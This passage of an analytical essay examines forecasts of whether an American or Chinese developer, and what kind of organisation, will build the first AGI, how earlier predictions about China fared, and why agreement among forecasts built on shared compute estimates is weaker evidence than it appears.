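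Metaculus also asks what kind of organisation will be first. In October 2026, 129 forecasters gave an 87% chance that the developer would be part of a for-profit corporation, and 97 gave an 11% chance that it would be part of a government project. Two years earlier, 92 forecasters gave a 4% chance that a university group would be first.

The low figure for governments is striking because Metaculus forecasters' median date for the launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI is February 2028, well before their median date for AGI. They may expect such a project to start too late, or to pay companies to do the work. Under Manifold's rules, a government-funded system would count as the company's if the company did most of the work.

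### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and surpass it by 2025. The prediction was wrong for frontier models, where China has been about seven months behind on average since 2023. But Schmidt was talking about AI as a whole, and China leads in some uses, such as industrial robots.

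The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, came closer in 2025 when it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard within about a year. According to the report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, for the prediction to come true, a Chinese model had to rank first on a broad test such as LMArena's overall ranking or the Artificial Analysis index, and stay there through routine updates. By mid-2026, Chinese models had reached LMArena's top five but had not taken and held first place.

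Kimi K3 ranked first on a coding leaderboard, but that result was too narrow to fulfil the prediction. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese models were close behind the leader in August but well behind by late November, although the index's method had changed by then. The prediction therefore appears to have failed, but it was reasonable. Scores were so close in August that a well-timed release could have made it come true without any Chinese company being nearer to AGI.

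*High stakes for nations in the great AI race*, from July 2025, argues that fierce competition and the quick spread of knowledge give China "tremendous momentum", and that a small, fast-growing team can threaten much larger rivals. Moonshot's success supports the point about small teams. But momentum should have narrowed the gap by now, and broad tests show little sign of that.

These failed predictions were too optimistic about China, but they are too few to establish a general bias. Forecasters have trouble even with much narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but the actual score was 81%. Forecasts for some other tests were too low. Those forecasts could be checked within a year, but nobody can yet check a forecast of who will build the first AGI.

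### Why their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

The forecasts that favour the United States rely on much of the same information. The AI Futures Project checked its estimate of national shares against a count of more than 500 AI supercomputers, probably the same count that Epoch AI has used. Anthropic puts Huawei's computing output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, close to Epoch AI's figure. Huawei doesn't publish its production, so outsiders have to infer it from limited evidence about factories, memory and smuggling. If China had far more compute than outsiders estimate, most of these forecasts would be wrong for the same reason.

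The reports also use much the same reasoning. They start with compute, add some allowance for talent and copying, and assume that AGI will come from scaling up and improving today's models. Some forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold probably read these reports.

Suppose three forecasts each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all three are wrong is 20%. The real forecasts are somewhere in between, since some considered other factors too. Recorded Future, for example, also looked at funding, talent and regulation.

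The measured gap between American and Chinese models is more independent evidence, because testers can compare models without knowing how many chips either country has. It supports the claim that American companies are ahead now, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they will still be ahead when someone builds AGI, especially if that happens after 2030.
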